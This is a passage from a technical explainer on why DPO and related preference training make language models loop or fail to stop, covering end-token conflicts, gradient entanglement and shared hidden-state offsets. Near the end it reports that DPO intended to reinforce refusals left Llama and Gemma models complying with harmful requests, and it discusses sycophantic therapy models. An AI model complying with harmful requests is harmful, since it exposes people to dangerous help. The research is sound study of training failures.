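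The closest thing to direct evidence is in an appendix, where Ren and Sutherland compare answers to 1,000 test questions from two versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B. One version was trained in the usual way, and the other's SFT stage also included the rejected responses, to make squeezing weaker. They removed degenerate answers before judging which version was better, which left slightly fewer than 1,000 comparisons, so some repetition did occur, apparently in a small share of answers. They print two examples and remark that such answers were less common in the modified version, as the theory predicts. Without counts of these answers from before and after DPO, we can't tell how much of the repetition DPO caused.

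The proposed link is still plausible. Suppose the model is repeating a 20-token phrase, the probabilities at every position match the four-token example, and A is always the token that continues the phrase. At first A has a probability of 0.60, so the chance of another full repetition is about 1 in 27,000. After five steps that reject D, A has a probability of 0.978 and the chance of another full repetition is 64%. Self-reinforcement would raise that chance further with each pass. Squeezing could also help loops start, since Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a higher initial probability reinforce themselves more strongly.

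Several parts of this account are still inferred. For repetition to occur, the concentration has to carry over from the training responses to text the model generates, and the favoured tokens have to form a phrase that leads back to its own beginning. Otherwise, the model may lose variety without repeating itself.

One could test this explanation by counting loops under both greedy decoding and sampling, before and after preference training. A squeezing step keeps all the tokens except the rejected one in the same order of probability, so greedy decoding would pick the same token as before unless training had rejected the top choice. If squeezing only sharpened the model's existing probabilities, it would have little effect on greedy decoding, but sampled text would become more like the original model's greedy text. If the trained model looped much more often than the original when both used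 greedy decoding, the increase would need some further explanation.

Squeezing could even prevent some loops. At the end of a complete answer, the end token is often the most probable token, and concentrating probability on it would make the model more likely to stop. Squeezing can produce endless text only if the end token has already stopped being the most probable token, or if some other part of training lowers its probability.

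## Third explanation: the model loses its ability to stop

The two responses in a preference pair normally finish with the same end token, so DPO raises that token's probability after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one. If the downward update is stronger, the model can become less likely to stop in general, even though the preference data never favored a response that failed to stop.

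Meta saw a similar problem while training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024. Including end tokens and header tokens (which mark who is addressing whom) in the DPO loss could cause "tail repetition" or answers that broke off abruptly. Meta therefore masked these tokens in both responses so that the loss ignored them. It hypothesized that tokens common to both responses create a conflict, because training has to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta did not report how often repetition occurred with and without masking.

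### Why the updates may not cancel

The exact cancellation described earlier does not apply to the end token, because the model reaches it from two different texts. Let $p^+$ be the end token's probability after the chosen response and $p^-$ its probability after the rejected one. By the rule used above for squeezing, a step of size $s$ raises the end token's logit by $s(1-p^+)$ after the chosen response and lowers it by $s(1-p^-)$ after the rejected one.

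Each push also affects the other position if the hidden states there are similar. Suppose that training changes only the output matrix $W$, that both hidden states have length 1, and that $c$ is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated states to 1 for identical ones. After the chosen response, the end token's logit then changes by

$$\Delta z_{\text{end}} = s\big[(1-p^+) - c\,(1-p^-)\big]$$

With $p^+ = 0.8$, $p^- = 0.6$, a step of size 1 and a similarity close to 1, the push up is 0.2 and the push down is 0.4, so the end token's logit falls by about 0.2. If a single other token holds the rest of the probability, its logit rises by the same amount, and the end token's probability drops from 0.80 to about 0.73. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the end token's probability would rise from 0.60 to about 0.69. The same conflict can thus make a model run on or stop too early, which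 fits the two faults that Meta described. The fall also depends on the hidden states being similar. In this example, the pushes cancel at a similarity of 0.5, and below that the end token's probability rises.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the same conflict for whole responses. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to move the model's weights to raise each of them fastest. One small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

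$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\big(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, β and DPO's weight on the pair. The dot product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ measures how much raising one response's probability also raises the other's, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small step cannot shrink the margin, whatever happens to each response's probability.

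Suppose the squared lengths of the gradients are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one. With a dot product of 0.5, the chosen response gains 0.5$C$ and the rejected one loses 3.5$C$, as intended. With a dot product of 1.5, both fall, the chosen response by 0.5$C$ and the rejected one by 2.5$C$. If the chosen response had the longer gradient instead, a large dot product would make both rise. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which is when both responses can lose probability.

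Yuan and colleagues then asked which tokens are responsible. In their simplified model, the two responses are identical except for one token in the middle. A DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before that position unchanged and raises the probability of the chosen token there. It lowers the probability of every shared token that follows in the chosen response, so a longer shared ending means a larger total loss. The proof assumes that, after the chosen token, each of these later tokens is more probable than it would be after the rejected token, and every alternative to it is less probable. They don't single out the end token, but it is the last token of any shared ending.

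They tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When the word "sentiment" followed the label in both responses, the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two contrasting labels pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

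The formula, however, made a wrong prediction for the runs with shared endings. The measured gradients met its condition for the chosen response to become more likely, but the response became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose. Their experiment is better evidence that shared endings cause the damage than it is for the exact threshold. It also measured only log-probabilities, not failures to stop.

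### What happened to short therapy answers

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at the end token. Lai and colleagues were training Chinese-language models to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer or changes the subject, the therapist should neither agree nor follow along, but models fine-tuned on therapy dialogues often did. To correct this, Lai and colleagues built 912 preference pairs. One response in each pair came from a model already fine-tuned for therapy, and GPT-4.1 edited it as little as possible to produce the other, though the two were still only 37% similar on average by edit distance. The responses were very short, averaging 16 characters for the chosen and 13 for the rejected.

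The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 182 test prompts. TD-DPO is the researchers' own method. The second column is the share of answers that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy, the habit of going along with the child.

| Training | Not sycophantic | Average tokens | 30 tokens or more | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 26.8 | 32.97% | 0.82% |
| SFT | 58.2% | 9.5 | 2.20% | 0.98% |
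| SFT, then DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 10.44% | 4.13% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 1.10% | 0.36% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.55% | 0.33% |

DPO taught the model the intended behavior, but repetition rose about fourfold. In one test, a child says that excavators have wings. The DPO model corrects the mistake and then asks "What type of machine is it?" many times. DPO also increased repetition outside such trick prompts, raising the share of repeated 4-grams from 0.58% to 4.34% on a separate set of 100 real therapy conversations.

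However, 10.44% of the 182 prompts is only 19 answers, compared with four after SFT. The DPO answers totaled about 3,200 tokens, only 1,500 more than after SFT, so either the output limit was low or very few answers ran on for long. Length alone isn't a sign of looping either, since the original model wrote longer answers than the DPO model and repeated itself far less.

Lai and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble stopping by giving each one a prompt with a complete reference answer and recording the probability that the end token came next. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT. They then let each model continue greedily for 16 more tokens, and the end token's probability stayed lower in the DPO model throughout. The DPO model also had more cases in which that probability never rose above 0.3, and more in which it never rose above 0.5. TD-DPO stayed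 close to SFT on most of these measures.

The DPO model repeated itself most and also gave the end token less probability than the SFT model did, but this is only a correlation. DPO changed many other probabilities at the same time, and a low end probability after the reference answer could mean that the model now tends to add another sentence. The training data may have encouraged this, since the chosen responses were about a quarter longer than the rejected ones and the therapy guidelines call for repeating the question after a wrong answer. But the data can't fully explain the repetition, because TD-DPO learned from the same pairs without becoming repetitive. Isolating the effect of the end token would require comparing two DPO runs that differ only in whether the loss includes it.

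This explanation fits SimPO less well. Because SimPO divides by length and the rejected responses were shorter, the downward push on a shared end token becomes about 27% stronger relative to the upward push. That should make stopping harder, yet SimPO's answers were shorter and less repetitive than the SFT model's. The settings may be part of the reason. Lai and colleagues list a single β of 0.08 for all their experiments, which is ordinary for DPO but at least 25 times smaller than Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. The good result may therefore not carry over to SimPO at its usual settings, and Li and colleagues found the opposite ordering in *ECHO*, with SimPO producing far more degenerate text than DPO.

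### Changing the weight of shared tokens

TD-DPO tries to keep preference training away from text that the two responses have in common. It marks each token of the rejected response as shared or different, and replaces the response's log-probability with a weighted sum:

$$\log \pi_{\text{weighted}}(y^-\mid x) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the token is different} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is shared} \end{cases}$$

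The chosen response keeps its ordinary weights of 1. If the end token counts as shared, TD-DPO halves the downward push on it and leaves the upward push unchanged. In the earlier example, the downward push falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which exactly cancels the upward push.

Lai and colleagues also tried applying the new weights to the chosen response only, applying them to both responses, and masking shared tokens completely in both responses. The table compares their results with the change in the end token's logit predicted from the example.

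| Variant | Weight of shared tokens (chosen, rejected) | Predicted change in end logit | Repeated 4-grams | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights on chosen only | 0.5, 1 | −0.3 | 5.28% | 17.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1, 1 | −0.2 | 4.13% | 17.8 |
| New weights on both | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.41% | 11.0 |
| Shared tokens masked in both | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.45% | 9.3 |
| New weights on rejected only (TD-DPO) | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.33% | 7.8 |

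Repetition falls in the order the calculation predicts. The exact changes depend on the probabilities chosen for the example, but the order of the first four rows is the same whenever ordinary DPO pushes the end token down. This is better evidence than the end-token measurements alone, because the researchers changed the weights and repetition changed with them. But it doesn't show that the end token in particular is the cause, because the same arithmetic applies to every shared token after the first difference, and most of the variants also gave extra weight to the tokens that differed.

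Lai and colleagues have a similar explanation. They compared the models trained with DPO and TD-DPO to the SFT model on reference answers. Both methods had changed the probabilities of the differing tokens by about the same amount, but DPO had changed the probabilities of the shared tokens more.

Masking all the tokens that the two responses share led to slightly more repetition than TD-DPO (0.45% against 0.33%), and the share of answers free of sycophancy fell from 92.3% to 87.9%. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared tokens act as anchors that keep the rest of the text stable. The drop in quality gives this some support, but the difference in repetition is tiny beside DPO's 4.13%, and masking removed nearly all of the damage. The comparison does suggest that keeping some upward pressure on shared tokens in the chosen response may be better than having none. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens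 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead selects tokens for masking by how common they are.

If similarity between the chosen and rejected responses causes repetition, less similar pairs should cause less of it. Lai and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses freely, which cut their average similarity from 37% to 22%. Under DPO, repetition was 4.57%, slightly higher than with minimal edits. This counts against a simple link between similarity and repetition, but the test also made the chosen responses 50% longer than the rejected ones, and both presumably still ended with the same token.

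The result was different for OTPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to parts of the two responses with similar meanings. Its repetition rate was 0.59% with the free rewrites and 1.93% with minimal edits. OTPO also lowered the end token's probability in the minimal-edit runs. A method that gives more weight to similar text should do worse when the responses are more alike, so these results fit the theory better than the DPO result does.

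### From a missed stop to a loop

Under greedy decoding, the answer ends when the end token is the most probable next token. A drop in its probability from 0.80 to 0.73 therefore doesn't change the output, but a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 can make the answer continue past that point if one other token holds the remaining probability.

With sampling, the effect is gradual. Suppose the model can stop at the end of any sentence. If the end token has a probability of 0.8 at each of these points, the chance of continuing past five in a row is about 0.03%. If the probability is 0.3, the chance is 17%.

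Once the model has passed the natural end of its answer, the question no longer determines what should come next, and the text just written becomes the strongest guide. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied a similar situation by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Within an answer, models tended to move from correct items to invented ones and then to repeats. Ivgi and colleagues propose that a model with no plausible continuation repeats earlier text because that text already fits the context.

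After the first repeat, self-reinforcement makes another more likely. If a model repeats its last sentence, it also returns to the point where it failed to stop before, and the text now contains an example of continuing past that point.

A model that misses its stop doesn't always start repeating itself. Ivgi and colleagues found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions made up more and repeated themselves less. A capable model that runs past its end may therefore ramble or make things up before it loops, if it loops at all. They also told the models to list more items, whereas a model that misses the end of a chat answer has no such instruction.

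*s1* (2025) interferes with stopping more directly. It blocks the special token that a reasoning model produces to end its chain of thought, and adds the word "Wait" to make the model think for longer. Doing this too often can send the model into a repetitive loop. The method involves no preference training, so preventing the model from stopping seems to be enough to cause repetition, although adding the same word each time may also contribute.

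### Changing only the end token

The closest thing to an experiment on the end token alone comes from another kind of training, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. The score is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's, and training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that students and teachers from the same model family often use different end tokens. If a student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives that token 0.001, the score is −6.7, even if the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to ending the answer with a different end token.

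In the Qwen3 experiment, the probability of the student's end token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Many answers reached the 7,168-token limit, often giving the correct solution early and then continuing with repetitive or redundant text. Allowing the decoder to stop at either end token barely helped, because the student assigned the teacher's token a probability of about one in 100 billion.

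Yang and colleagues then treated all the end tokens as a single action and scored their combined probability. In the example, the score would change from −6.7 to about +0.1. The scores of all other tokens stayed the same. Answers became much shorter in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and far fewer reached the limit. This is strong evidence that lowering the end token's probability can by itself produce text that doesn't stop, at least in distillation. It doesn't show whether DPO lowers that probability enough to do the same, because a teacher that uses a different end token penalises stopping every time, while DPO also rewards stopping after each chosen response.

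Correcting the scores did not always solve the problem. When the student was an early version of another model, K2-Horizon, its end tokens lost nearly all their probability late in training, and almost every answer reached the length limit. This happened with both the original and the corrected scores, so the mismatch between end tokens cannot be the cause. Yang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but a model can also lose its ability to stop through changes that the training signal for the end token doesn't explain.

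## Fourth explanation: a hidden shift lifts one token everywhere

Li and colleagues trace loops to a vector that preference training adds to the final hidden state. This vector is nearly the same across positions, prompts and responses. If it points towards one token's row in the output matrix $W$, that token's logit rises everywhere until it is higher than all the others, including the end token's. The loss does little to prevent this, because a shift that lowers both responses' scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged.

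### From a shared shift to a takeover

To measure the shift, Li and colleagues feed the same rejected responses to the model from before training and the model from after it. They call the change in the final hidden state at position $t$ the displacement, $\Delta h_t$, and split it into two parts:

$$\Delta h_t = \bar b + r_t$$

The common-mode offset $\bar b$ is the displacement averaged over all positions in each response, then over a set of responses, usually 80. The residual $r_t$ is what remains at position $t$ after subtracting $\bar b$. If $W$ hasn't changed, the logits at position $t$ change by $W\bar b + Wr_t$, and the first term is the same at every position.

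Suppose hidden states have just two numbers, and training moves them by (3, 1) at one position and (3, −1) at another. The offset is the average shift, (3, 0), and the residuals are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A rare token with the row (8, 0) gains 8 × 3 = 24 from the offset, while the model's most likely token, with the row (1, 2), gains 1 × 3 = 3. The offset narrows the gap between them by 21 nats.

Whether that is enough depends on how far behind the rare token started. Let $m_t$ be the favourite's original lead at a given position, and let $g_t$ be the amount by which the offset reduces that lead. Li and colleagues call the ratio $D_t = g_t/m_t$ the dose. With the offset alone, the rare token overtakes the favourite when the dose exceeds one. The table shows what happens to a token that starts 20 nats behind, assuming only these two tokens matter.

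| Ground gained (nats) | Dose | Probability of the rare token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 22 | 1.1 | 88% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 99.995% |

The offset can close half the gap between the rare token and the most likely token with almost no visible effect on the text, and then a few more nats give the rare token most of the probability. Since the lift doesn't depend on the preceding text, the token can repeat without any self-reinforcement. It can also prevent an answer from ending by becoming more likely than the end token, which is usually the most likely token at that point.

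The residual can prevent a takeover. In the two-number example, the favourite gains another 2 from the residual at the first position and loses 2 at the second. The rare token's net gain is therefore 19 at the first position, 1 short of the 20 it needs, and 23 at the second.

Li and colleagues call the result a vocabulary well. They add up the probability that tokens have lost since training began, which they call the released mass, and find the share that went to the token that gained most. If that share is more than half, a well has formed. They measure this on existing rejected responses, so they can detect a well before anyone samples an answer.

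### Why the loss hardly reacts

Raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. If a token with log-probability −20 gains 30 nats and the other logits stay the same, every other token loses about 10 nats. A chosen response that averaged −1 per token falls to −11, and a rejected one that averaged −1.5 falls to −11.5. The gap is still 0.5, so a loss that depends only on the gap between these averages doesn't change.

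In practice the rare token is a little more likely in some contexts than in others, so the cancellation isn't exact. Li and colleagues measured the remainder by adding the offsets from four collapsing runs to the models those runs had started from. The scores of both responses fell by 15 to 65 nats per token, but the margin between them moved by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. (Here the margin is the plain difference in average log-probability, without β.)

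Some of this imbalance would arise with any shared shift. Random vectors of the same length also moved the two scores together, by roughly 5 to 25 times as much as they changed the difference between them. The trained offsets had a more lopsided and far larger effect. The random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.3 to 2 nats.

The offset is shared across responses. Li and colleagues computed it separately for each of 900 rejected responses in six runs and compared the directions using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The median cosine with the overall average was above 0.97 in every run. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.996 between the chosen and rejected sides of a pair.

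But the fact that a shift leaves the loss unchanged doesn't explain why the shift grows. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to gradient entanglement, which arises because every position and both responses depend on the same weights. A shared offset appeared even without preference pairs, when they trained Llama-2 only to imitate the chosen responses. Its length was 56, compared with 92 in their main run. It raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and no well formed. The ranking loss seems to affect mainly the offset's direction.

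### The main run and its replications

The main run started from Llama-2-7B, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. Li and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights frozen. Their data consisted of 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. For a list of $K$ responses, the loss is

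$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta s(y^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta s(y^{(j)})}}$$

where $s(y)$ is a response's average log-probability per token and $y^{(1)}$ is the best response. The loss rewards the model for ranking the best response above the other three, then the second above the remaining two, and then the third above the last. With only two responses, it is SimPO without the target γ.

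After 504 steps, or three passes over the data, the model had reached the near-perfect ranking described at the start. By then the token "textt", which had ranked very low in the original model's vocabulary, had received 89% of the released mass. Of the sampled answers, 96% were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated "textt".

Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for up to six times the original 504 steps. Fourteen lineages collapsed by their criterion, six of them within the first 504 steps. The table shows some of the runs.

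| Model | Steps (multiples of 504) | Released mass on top token | Degenerate answers | Favoured text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 89.4% | 96.0% | "textt" |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1 | 95.1% | 100% | a code-comment marker |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 93.9% | 99.3% | a fragment of East Asian script |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 87.6% | 18.3% | ".scalablytyped" |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6 | 89.6% | 21.0% | "contador" |
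| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 12.5% | 0% | forms of "crash" |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 43.7% | 10.7% | ordinary tokens |

Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed if either one token takes most of the released mass or most answers degenerate, so a collapsed run does not always have mostly looping answers. In 11 of the 14 models, most sampled answers were degenerate or dominated by forms of one word. The other three, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, had formed deep wells, but only 8% to 21% of their answers were degenerate by the standard count.

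That count can miss failures. It shows none for Gemma-2-9B, although 11 of the 12 saved answers cycled through forms of "crash". Li and colleagues also describe wells that take effect only after the visible answer has ended, and others that produce text that keeps changing instead of repeating exactly. So 14 of 17 is a good estimate of how often this training badly distorted the model's probabilities, but it overstates how often users would have seen a loop.

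The failure also occurs without adapters. In two earlier runs that trained all of Llama-2's weights, Li and colleagues noticed that a well formed once the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached a certain value. They predicted in writing that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. The prediction used only the learning rate, so it doesn't test whether the offset is the cause.

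### Manipulating the offset

Li and colleagues tested the cause by manipulating the offset in four ways.

They took the original model's hidden states on rejected responses and added either the offset or the residuals. The offset alone made the well token the most likely next token at nearly every position, more often than in the fully trained model. The residuals alone rarely did. The offset is therefore enough to create the well on existing text, and the residuals partly counteract it. In the runs that trained all the weights, $W$ also changed, but its new rows alone made the well token the most likely at no more than 1.5% of positions, compared with 98% to 100% for the offset.

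**Removing the offset from the rejected scores.** They reran the Llama-2 training, subtracting the current offset from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses. Pointing the offset at a rare token then no longer lowered those scores. The offset still grew to most of its usual length, but it no longer pointed towards any particular token, and no well appeared. This shows that a long offset is not enough to form a well and that the offset's direction depends on how it enters the loss. The test is not fully clean, because the correction applies only to the rejected responses. An offset that lowers the chosen response's score should now shrink the margin, so the loss would penalize it.

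Adding the offset to the original model's final hidden state at every position, without any fine-tuning, made the well token dominate the output on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length produced no well, so the offset's direction matters. A quarter of the offset was too little to create a well, but half made the well token the top prediction at nearly every position, consistent with the predicted threshold. When the part of the offset that pointed at the well token was removed, the rest still made the model collapse onto a different token.

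Any vector that raises a token's probability far enough will make the model repeat that token, so part of this result follows from arithmetic. The important finding is that preference training produced such a vector, and that the vector alone was enough to make generation fail.

They subtracted the offset's contribution, $W\bar b$, from the logits while the collapsed Llama-2 model generated greedily from 60 held-out prompts. The table's log-probabilities are per-token averages on existing responses.

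| Subtracted from the logits | Degenerate answers | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.37 | −65.01 |
| Only the well token's lift | 22% | −8.73 | −54.64 |
| The eight largest lifts | 65% | −7.17 | −48.76 |
| Half of the whole offset | 0% | −4.70 | −39.44 |
| The whole offset | 7% | −5.34 | −24.98 |

Subtracting half the offset stopped the degeneration completely, which is strong evidence that this model's collapse depended on the offset. Blocking a single token was less effective, because in some answers a rare Cyrillic token that the same offset had lifted was repeated instead. Li and colleagues report that the recovered model continued text normally but did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

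The last two columns complicate the claim that the offset hardly affects the loss. Removing the whole offset from the trained model cut the margin between chosen and rejected responses from about 52 nats to 20, although the offset contributed almost nothing to the margin when Li and colleagues added it to the original model.

The residuals could explain the difference. On held-out driving lists, the offset alone lowered the chosen responses by 65 nats per token, but full training lowered them by only 21, so the residuals must have restored much of the loss. If they restored less for rejected responses, the offset and residuals together would widen the margin between the two. The training loss would then reward the combination, which would help explain why the offset keeps growing.

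Li and colleagues also tested whether the problem was that all the logits had grown too large. They added a penalty on the logits' overall scale, which reduced their measure of that scale by a factor of 2.5. A single token still received 65% to 66% of the released mass, compared with 74% without the penalty, so overall scale is unlikely to be the main cause.

### A threshold that doesn't guarantee collapse

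The dose predicts when a well becomes possible better than it predicts whether one will form. Li and colleagues examined 510 snapshots from training runs, including three that stayed healthy. The well token was never the most likely token at a majority of positions while the median dose was below one. In the nine collapsing models they measured every 50 steps, the median dose passed one before the well token led at a majority of positions, and was between 1.1 and 4.1 in the first snapshot where it did. The takeover was quick, lasting 100 to 300 steps. The offset might therefore give early warning of a collapse.

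Llama-3.2-3B passed the threshold without collapsing. Its median dose reached 2.75 for the common word fragment "e", and its rejected responses lost more than 30 nats per token. Yet "e" became the most likely token at only 29% of positions, compared with 83% for the well token in Llama-2, and the model's answers stayed nearly as fluent as before training. The dose leaves out the residuals, which can hold a token back at some positions, as in the two-number example. Controlling the offset doesn't rule out every well, because the residuals can also lift a token. This happened in some long runs of OLMo models where Li and colleagues penalised the offset during training, and the lifted token still took much of the released mass.

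### Shared shifts in other fine-tuned models

Independent work makes it more plausible that fine-tuning produces a shared shift. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as consistently choosing risky or safe options. They found that almost all the vectors the adapter added at 40 positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, lay along a single line. The training was supervised, though, and caused no collapse.

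Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found similar shifts in 33 models trained on narrow topics. Adding the average shift to a model at every position made its answers resemble the training data, even when the prompt was unrelated to the topic. They measured the middle layers, whereas Li and colleagues measured the last hidden state.

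Their results also suggest that narrow data may exaggerate the effect. Broad chat training left little or no detectable shift, and mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably. The driving lists are narrow, so the main run may be especially prone to the offset. But narrow data can't be a requirement, because Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, which covers a wide range of requests, and it collapsed onto the token "Conf".

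For DPO itself, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) report that training Llama-2-7B moved its hidden states mostly along one direction. Subtracting that direction nearly restored the original behaviour, and pushing the original model too far along it made its answers drift from what the prompt had asked. They start from the gap between the logits of a chosen and a rejected token at the same position:

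$$z_+ - z_- = h \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

Here $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the two tokens' rows in $W$, so moving $h$ along $w_+ - w_-$ widens the gap fastest. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that this does not by itself imply one direction for all training pairs, because different pairs involve different tokens. This shift also differs from the common-mode offset. Raina and colleagues describe movement in the direction that the loss rewards, whereas the offsets in Li and colleagues' collapsing runs were nearly perpendicular to the direction that would most increase the original model's margin, with cosines of at most 0.16.

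### An unusual loss and mostly base models

Li and colleagues' main runs used a loss that few people would choose for a finished model. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind this loss with a second term, which trains the model to imitate the best response, to keep its replies fluent. Removing that term in training on pairs lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 21.5 to 9.9. Also removing a setting that made training push less hard on responses of similar quality lowered the score to 5.1. The main runs had neither safeguard, so some loss of quality was to be expected.

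Their β was also small, 0.12 for most lists, far below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. At 0.12, a gap of 10 nats per token between two responses still leaves the push at almost half its initial strength, so training keeps separating responses that the model already ranks correctly. Ordinary DPO also produced an offset in their experiments, but not a well.

Li and colleagues ran most experiments only once. They repeated the main Llama-2 settings with two more random seeds on each dataset. Every repeat collapsed onto the same token as the original run, and the length of the offset was within 3% of the original. The two Llama-2 results are therefore solid, but there is less evidence that the results for the other models would repeat.

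Most runs also skipped SFT. SFT could protect a model by increasing the favourite token's lead, but the protection looks modest. In an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the lead over three candidate well tokens was between 2% smaller and 22% larger than in the base model. When Li and colleagues transplanted an offset from a collapsed Llama-3.1 run, its median dose was 1.12 in the SFT version and 1.27 in the base model, above the threshold in both. But when they trained the SFT version with SimPO, the model's offset grew without lifting any token close to the threshold.

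## Where does the lost probability go?

When preference training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other text must become more likely. According to the squeezing account, the lost probability goes to tokens the model already favoured. Li and colleagues instead found that it went to tokens that typically started 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, which makes them at least 24 million times less probable. Other experiments suggest that it goes to fluent answers that contain no strange tokens and don't loop.

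### Fluent answers with the wrong meaning

Razin and colleagues saw fluent answers gain probability in a simple setting. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the model replied with a single token. After a short SFT stage, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens, then repeated this with other prompts. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

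The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred, rejected | Fall in preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No", "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No", "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure", "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
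| OLMo-1B | "Yes", "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes", "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |

Probability moved to variants of the preferred token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but often moved to a token that meant something else when their meanings were similar.

The change of meaning was sometimes brief. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers in any run. The starting model also mattered. In OLMo-1B without the SFT stage, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and "Yes" did not gain notably.

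Razin and colleagues explain the change of meaning by the geometry of the output matrix $W$. To widen the gap between two tokens, training moves the hidden state along the difference between their rows, $w_+ - w_-$. They prove that any other token $z$ then gains log-probability in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. "Never" is roughly an emphatic "No", so subtracting its row from the row for "No" can leave a direction that points towards "Yes".

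Suppose the rows are (−1, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting the "Never" row from the "No" row gives (2, 1). Adding that to the hidden state changes the logits by −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". If their probabilities started at 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, "No" falls to 0.09 and "Yes" rises to 0.91. The step still lowers the loss, because "No" is now over 2,000 times as probable as "Never", up from 16 times.

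This can happen only if the hidden state changes. Razin and colleagues prove that training on a single pair of one-token answers cannot lower the preferred token's probability if only $W$ changes. This result is consistent with the cancellation described for squeezing.

In longer answers, the outcome also depends on how similar the two responses' hidden states are. The theory includes a formula for working out which longer responses gain probability, but Razin and colleagues found it hard to say in general what kind of text these would be and left the question to future work.

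"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" gives a partial answer for refusals, which are easy to classify. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals. Training cut the refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the same procedure cut Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, because probability moved from refusing to complying. Displacement can therefore be severe without causing repetition. In the refusal experiment, the damage was that the models answered harmful requests, and the one-token answers in the paper's other experiments were too short to loop.

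### A model that ignores word order

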